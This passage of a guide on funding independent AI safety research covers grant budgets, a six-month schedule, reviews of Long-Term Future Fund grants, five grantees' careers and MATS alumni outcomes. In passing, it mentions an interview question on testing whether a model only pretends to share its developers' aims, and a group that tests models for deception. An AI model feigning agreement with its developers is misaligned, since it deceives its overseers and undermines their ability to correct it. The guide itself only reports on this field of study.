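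A project that tries 20 variations of a method and reports the best score now proves little about its author, since an AI agent could have done most of it in a few days. The write-up should explain why the question was worth asking, which approaches the author abandoned and how they tried to disprove the main result, so that readers can judge the author's research taste as well as the agent's output.

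Computing costs money even when labour is cheap. MATS budgeted $1,000 a week for each fellow's computing in early 2026 and planned to double that for the next cohort. At $1,000 a week, a six-month grant would need $26,000 for computing, about five times what the engineer in the earlier budget example set aside. A solo researcher with $5,000 needs to ask a smaller question or use much smaller models.

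### A plan for a six-month grant

Six months is about 26 weeks, and Google DeepMind's hiring process usually takes at least a couple of months. Someone who waits until the grant ends to apply may spend those months living on savings. Someone who applies in the first month has nothing to show yet. This schedule is a compromise:

| When | Research | Feedback and applications |
|---|---|---|
| Before starting | Reproduce the main result of the paper the project extends | Agree on a call every two weeks with a mentor or co-author, and find a desk in a shared office |
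| Month 1 | Measure the variation between identical runs, then get a first new result | Post a one-page plan and send it to at least three researchers |
| Month 2 | Work in two-week sprints, and decide in week 8 whether to stop | Send early results to the first author of the original paper |
| Month 3 | Finish the main experiments | Publish a short post with the code, and ask someone to rerun the main result |
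| Month 4 | Fix the problems that readers found | Ask for references, and apply to the slowest employers, to fellowships and for more funding |
| Month 5 | Turn the post into a paper and submit it to a workshop | Apply to the remaining employers and practise for interviews |
| Month 6 | Release the data and stop starting experiments | Do interviews and work trials |

If the first project fails in week 8, there are still 18 weeks left for another. A short, honest post about the failure is still worth publishing. Nanda often thinks well of people who release careful negative results.

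By the start of month 4, the mentor or co-author will have had six or seven calls with the grantee. A reference requested earlier would probably be thin, because hiring managers find even three months too short to judge independence. The grantee should ask referees to comment on research taste, speed, communication and independence, the qualities MATS Research would like fellowship mentors to assess.

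The MATS fellow advised newcomers not to apply for jobs during the main programme, because earning a better reference from their mentor was a better use of the time. But MATS offers an extension in which fellows can look for work, and most grantees have no equivalent. *Stop Applying And Get To Work* goes further and tells people who keep getting rejected to stop seeking approval and do the work that needs doing. Its author had prioritised applications for about seven months, longer than this whole grant. The advice is explicitly for people who can motivate themselves and have enough savings, so a grantee whose money runs out in month 6 can't safely follow it.

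Google DeepMind strongly encourages applicants to include a note with one blunt paragraph on why they would fit the team and another on why they want to join. A person reads this note, and a grantee without a safety job on their CV needs it to explain why they changed fields. Interviews at safety organisations can include brainstorming about research problems, such as how to test whether a model is only pretending to share its developers' aims. *Tips for cracking the AI safety technical interview* recommends asking the recruiter which kinds of question to expect.

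Applicants needn't limit themselves to advertised jobs. A friend of Ngo's worked at four leading alignment organisations, and none of those jobs existed until she suggested that the organisation hire someone with her skills.

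## What happened to people who took this route

No funder seems to have published how many of its grantees went on to get AI safety jobs. The closest substitute is a 2021 review of early LTFF grants, which measured something broader.

### A review of early LTFF grants

Nuño Sempere, who was looking into how to evaluate charitable projects, checked what had become of the grants from two LTFF rounds, November 2018 and April 2019. The grantees had therefore had at least two years to produce something. Sempere, in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, ran a brief search for each one on Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum, and judged whether the grant had achieved its purpose or something similarly valuable. He skipped five grants worth $195,000 because of possible conflicts of interest. The other 23 came out like this:

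| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

By this count, 11 of the 23 grants (48%) met or beat expectations. If all six grants with very little information also went well, the share would be 74%. Sempere gave a success rate of 30% to 40%, which is closer to the share of the money that went to successful grants (41%) than to the share of grants that succeeded.

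None of these figures is a job placement rate. Only one of the 23 grants was for upskilling. Others included $39,000 for Robert Miles's YouTube videos about alignment, whose average audience grew from about 20,000 to 107,000, and $50,000 for a community centre in Moscow. Sempere kept nearly all the individual assessments private because a bad review could hurt people who had taken a sensible risk, so nobody else can pick out the researchers and look up their jobs. The fund also changed a lot after 2019.

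Sempere observed that grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied to do did much better than the rest. Individuals with a research direction mostly did well. Those who didn't do well seemed to have vaguer plans, though Sempere admitted that he might be calling the plans vague because they had failed. At first he also took a missing online record as a sign of failure. He learned only by following up, which a hiring manager is unlikely to do, that some of these grantees had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

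The LTFF never published a fuller version of this exercise in its main public statements. Neither its 2024 fundraising post nor *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* gives figures on grantees' later careers. EA Funds has promised that reports on the new Transformative AI Fund will break down grants by cause area, size and assessed impact. Those reports could cover grantees' careers, but EA Funds hasn't said that they will.

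### Five careers

The stories of the five people below show how a grant can lead to a job or fail to. These people are easy to trace because they wrote about their experience or became well known, so their stories aren't evidence of how often each outcome happens.

**Jay Bailey** had worked as a software engineer for three and a half years, including 18 months at Amazon. Bailey had a degree from a university ranked around 1,000th in the world, and Bailey's only machine learning experience was half of an online course. In *Reflections on my 5-month alignment upskilling grant*, Bailey describes offering the LTFF a choice of three stipends, at 50%, 75% and 100% of a contractor's salary. The fund chose 75% and added money for tutoring and computing.

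Bailey planned to do about 25 hours of concentrated work a week but managed about 20 hours of work in total. That was enough to reproduce several reinforcement learning algorithms, build a transformer (the type of network behind language models) from scratch and write up one algorithm in an explanation that a training programme then used. People at the labs where Bailey hoped to work had commented on the study plan, and their comments removed a lot of mathematics that had seemed necessary to learn first. The plan also left time to choose a subfield later. When language models became the obvious subject, Bailey switched to them, and probably wouldn't have got into MATS otherwise.

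The MATS place came five months into the grant. It had its own stipend, so Bailey still owed the LTFF six to eight weeks of work and planned to do it afterwards. The route worked as intended, but with a fellowship between the grant and the job. According to Bailey's own profile, *Jay Bailey*, Bailey spent 18 months at the UK's AI Security Institute after MATS and is now head of technology and standards at Arcadia Impact, a nonprofit. That job includes maintaining a public collection of AI tests under contract to the same institute.

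**Marius Hobbhahn** is probably the fund's best-known success among individual researchers. In July 2022 the LTFF awarded him $30,103, or about $3,300 a month, for nine months of safety research alongside his PhD in machine learning. *Marius Hobbhahn*, a page from the same grantmakers' AI Risk Mitigation Fund, says he wrote several papers with top researchers during this period. In May 2023 he co-founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour such as deception, and he still runs it. Open Philanthropy gave Apollo $1,535,480 for start-up costs.

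It's hard to say how much of this the grant caused. Hobbhahn had published well-regarded safety posts before he applied. His CV shows that he also worked part-time at Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, from the month before the award. He also attended MATS, and says that without it Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened". MATS uses that quote in its advertising. The LTFF and MATS may both be right to count him as a success.

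**Adam Shimi** had finished a PhD on the theory of distributed computing in 2020 and started writing about alignment when the Long-Term Future Fund gave him $60,000 for a year of independent research while he looked for a position. In the fund's write-up, *May 2021* (2021), the manager Adam Gleave wrote that he set a fairly high bar for long periods of independent work because "it is hard to be a productive researcher in isolation". Shimi met it because he already had research experience, Evan Hubinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was informally mentoring him for about an hour a week, and the pandemic had made jobs unusually hard to find. Gleave's main worry was that Shimi's earlier papers had been cited only six times.

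Shimi planned to spend the grant year summarising more of the existing research and working on a formal definition of what it means for a system to have goals. He later joined Conjecture, an alignment company, where he studied why alignment is difficult and how researchers should approach it.

**rmoehn**, a programmer in southern Japan, left the field after four years of trying to get in. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano funded him for nine months between January 2019 and January 2020. The LTFF and another fund then turned him down. In *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020), he mainly blames himself, saying his results weren't clearly good enough for Christiano to continue and he hadn't built relationships with people who could have convinced the other funders. He lived far from other researchers and knew less mathematics and machine learning than his competitors.

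He had spent much of the first year trying to get a job or internship at an alignment organisation, and later built software partly to persuade particular organisations to hire him. A single application could take up to a week, which left him much less time for research. At first he thought his biggest mistake was chasing results and jobs before learning the basics. Nine months later he added that projects might have been fine if he had stayed in one area, because each change of subject meant starting again. He also agreed with a commenter who thought he should have taken an ordinary machine learning job for a year or two, then applied to safety teams. Instead he went back to software engineering, though he helped run admissions for a research camp the following winter.

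**John Wentworth**, whose guide to independent research came up earlier, never wanted his grant to lead to a job. In the same 2021 round as Shimi's grant, the LTFF gave him $35,000 to test whether very different minds would tend to form the same high-level concepts. Four of the five managers who scored the application gave it the maximum. A year later, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (Filan, 2022) introduced him as an independent researcher. Wentworth's *The Plan* (2025) describes a research plan that had changed little over several years, which shows that he kept his own agenda, though not that he was still self-employed. A survey that counted only jobs would have recorded his grant as a failure, despite the managers' high scores.

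Of the four people who wanted a position, three got or created one, and all three had a fellowship or regular contact with an experienced researcher. The fourth, rmoehn, had a prominent funder but, by his own account, too few relationships. Four people are too few to establish a pattern, but these cases fit what employers say about references.

### How fellowship alumni have fared

MATS has published much more about its alumni than the LTFF did about its grantees. One group is especially relevant because its members continued their MATS projects on outside grants, generally from the LTFF or Open Philanthropy. There were 36 of them, and they worked for four months from April 2024. MATS heard back from 18 about five months after the end:

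- Six were doing independent research.
- Four were doing PhDs.
- Three had no work.
- Between one and three had jobs at safety organisations. The report's summary gives 6% at technical safety organisations, while its main text gives about 17% at "established orgs".

Most of the group had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who planned this and succeeded. One person got a technical job at such a company, though not in safety.

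These were strong candidates who had finished MATS and needed a mentor's endorsement and a good research plan to continue. About three-quarters of them published their work in some form. Yet five months later, more of them were still doing independent research than working at a safety organisation. MATS attributed unemployment in the group partly to weak backup plans and partly to gaps in technical skill or research experience. It also noted that there were fewer safety jobs than people who wanted them.

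MATS also says 61% of the group were working full-time on AI safety. If that figure includes all six independent researchers, they make up more than half of it. Someone living on a second grant counts as a success by this measure, even without the job this route is supposed to lead to.

Results were better in an earlier survey, from 2024, of alumni of the first four MATS programmes. Of the 72 who replied, 49% (about 35 people) were working or interning on alignment or on controlling AI systems, and another 29% were doing independent alignment research. Only 46% of alumni replied, which implies about 157 in total. The share of all alumni with such jobs or internships could therefore be anywhere from 22%, if no non-respondents had one, to 76%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but people with good news are usually more willing to respond, which may have raised the 49% figure. One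 respondent had been applying for safety jobs for years and found short-term grants "too stressful". Another called independent research gruelling and lonely.

The most favourable figure comes from MATS's advertising. MATS says that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 work in AI safety or security, and that 10% co-founded active start-ups in the field. These alumni include the people who continued their projects in 2024, some of whom presumably found jobs after the five-month survey, so the survey should not be treated as their final outcome. But "working in AI safety" may again include people without an employer.

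Comparing the 80% with a guess about LTFF grantees wouldn't show how much better MATS is, because people who can get through its more selective process would have had better job prospects anyway. MATS made offers to about 120 of roughly 2,200 applicants for summer 2026, or about 5%, while the LTFF funded about 30% of applicants in 2022–23. The two groups also overlap, since most MATS fellows in recent cohorts applied to the LTFF.

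Still, MATS provides things a grant doesn't. When MATS asked alumni in 2025 what had helped them, 32 named better skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. MATS warns that respondents were disproportionately engaged and successful alumni. A hard-working grantee can improve their skills and CV alone, but connections and references are harder to get that way.

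### What the grantmakers say

In *A Qualitative Case for LTFF*, a fundraising post from December 2024, one of the fund's managers wrote that many people working on existential risk "owe a sizable fraction of their career start to LTFF". The manager also admitted that grantees often have a poor time. This admission deserves more weight than the claim about careers, because it could only make donors less willing to give.

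The manager didn't count these career starts, but asked readers to think of junior people they respected in the field and search for each name together with "LTFF". This can show that the fund supported some successful people early on, which is almost certainly true. But survivorship bias prevents it from showing how likely a grantee is to succeed, because nobody will think of the grantees who left the field.

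A funder's list of past grants has the same problem. When several LTFF managers started the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, they introduced their record with 12 grants, though the LTFF had made hundreds by then. The new fund's *Grants* includes grants to Hobbhahn, to the researcher Alexander Turner ($220,000), and to Arthur Conmy ($52,000 for six months of work with Neel Nanda). Donors can reasonably use such a list to see what the managers can find, but an applicant would learn more from 12 grants drawn at random.

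Failure is also harder to see because people have little reason to write about it. rmoehn's post was his most popular on LessWrong, perhaps because so few people publish accounts like it. Sempere found very little information about six grants, and many others may have left no record at all.

### The fund's odds and the grantee's

EA Funds expects most of the Transformative AI Fund's grants to achieve little. The fund can still do well if a few grants are very successful, but most grantees won't be among those few.

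In an invented example, a fund makes 100 grants of $50,000, for a total of $5 million. Each grantee has a 2% chance of starting something like Apollo, which the fund values at $4 million, and a 28% chance of getting an ordinary safety job, which it values at $50,000. The other 70% of the time, nothing lasting comes of the grant.

The fund spends $5 million on 100 grants, which on average produce two big successes worth a total of $8 million and 28 jobs worth a total of $1.4 million. That is $9.4 million of value, or $94,000 per grant, but the typical grantee finishes without a job. Without the big successes, the fund would get back only 28 cents on the dollar. Each grantee has a 2% chance of a big success, so the fund has an 87% chance of at least one if the outcomes are independent.

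The fund can also make up for this year's losses with next year's grants, but a grantee who gave up a salary and spent six months on a failed project still has to pay next month's rent. Even when a project is a big success, the founder gets a demanding job, while the fund counts the benefit to the whole field.

This is also why Sempere's success rate is a poor measure of how well the LTFF did. One reader's first reaction was that so many successes meant the fund was taking too few risks. Sempere found it strange to think better of a fund because more of its grants had failed, and said this would make sense only if the safe grants were worth much less than the average risky one. Another reader pointed out that his table was consistent with a single grant having produced 99% of the value. That possibility matters a lot to donors, but a prospective grantee cares more about the ordinary outcomes,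 which the public record hardly covers.

Even a reliable placement rate wouldn't show what grantees would have done without the money. Suppose that 20 of the 30 successful people in the example would have found safety work within a year anyway, by applying directly or through a fellowship. The fund could truthfully report 30 successes, but the grant would have changed the outcome for only 10 people out of 100.

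Gleave thought it quite rare for the LTFF to change the course of someone's career by funding a PhD, since most talented researchers find the money elsewhere. He expected that these grants had most often just helped people start sooner. Getting someone into the field a year earlier can be worth the cost, but it's a smaller benefit than bringing in someone who would otherwise never have joined.

The LTFF probably had the records for a better test. Somebody could compare the later careers of applicants who scored just above and just below the funding bar, or of similar applicants who got different answers because the bar had moved. Some rejected applicants will have found other funders, which would make the effect of a grant look smaller than it was. But an applicant would still learn more from this comparison than from any list of successful grantees.
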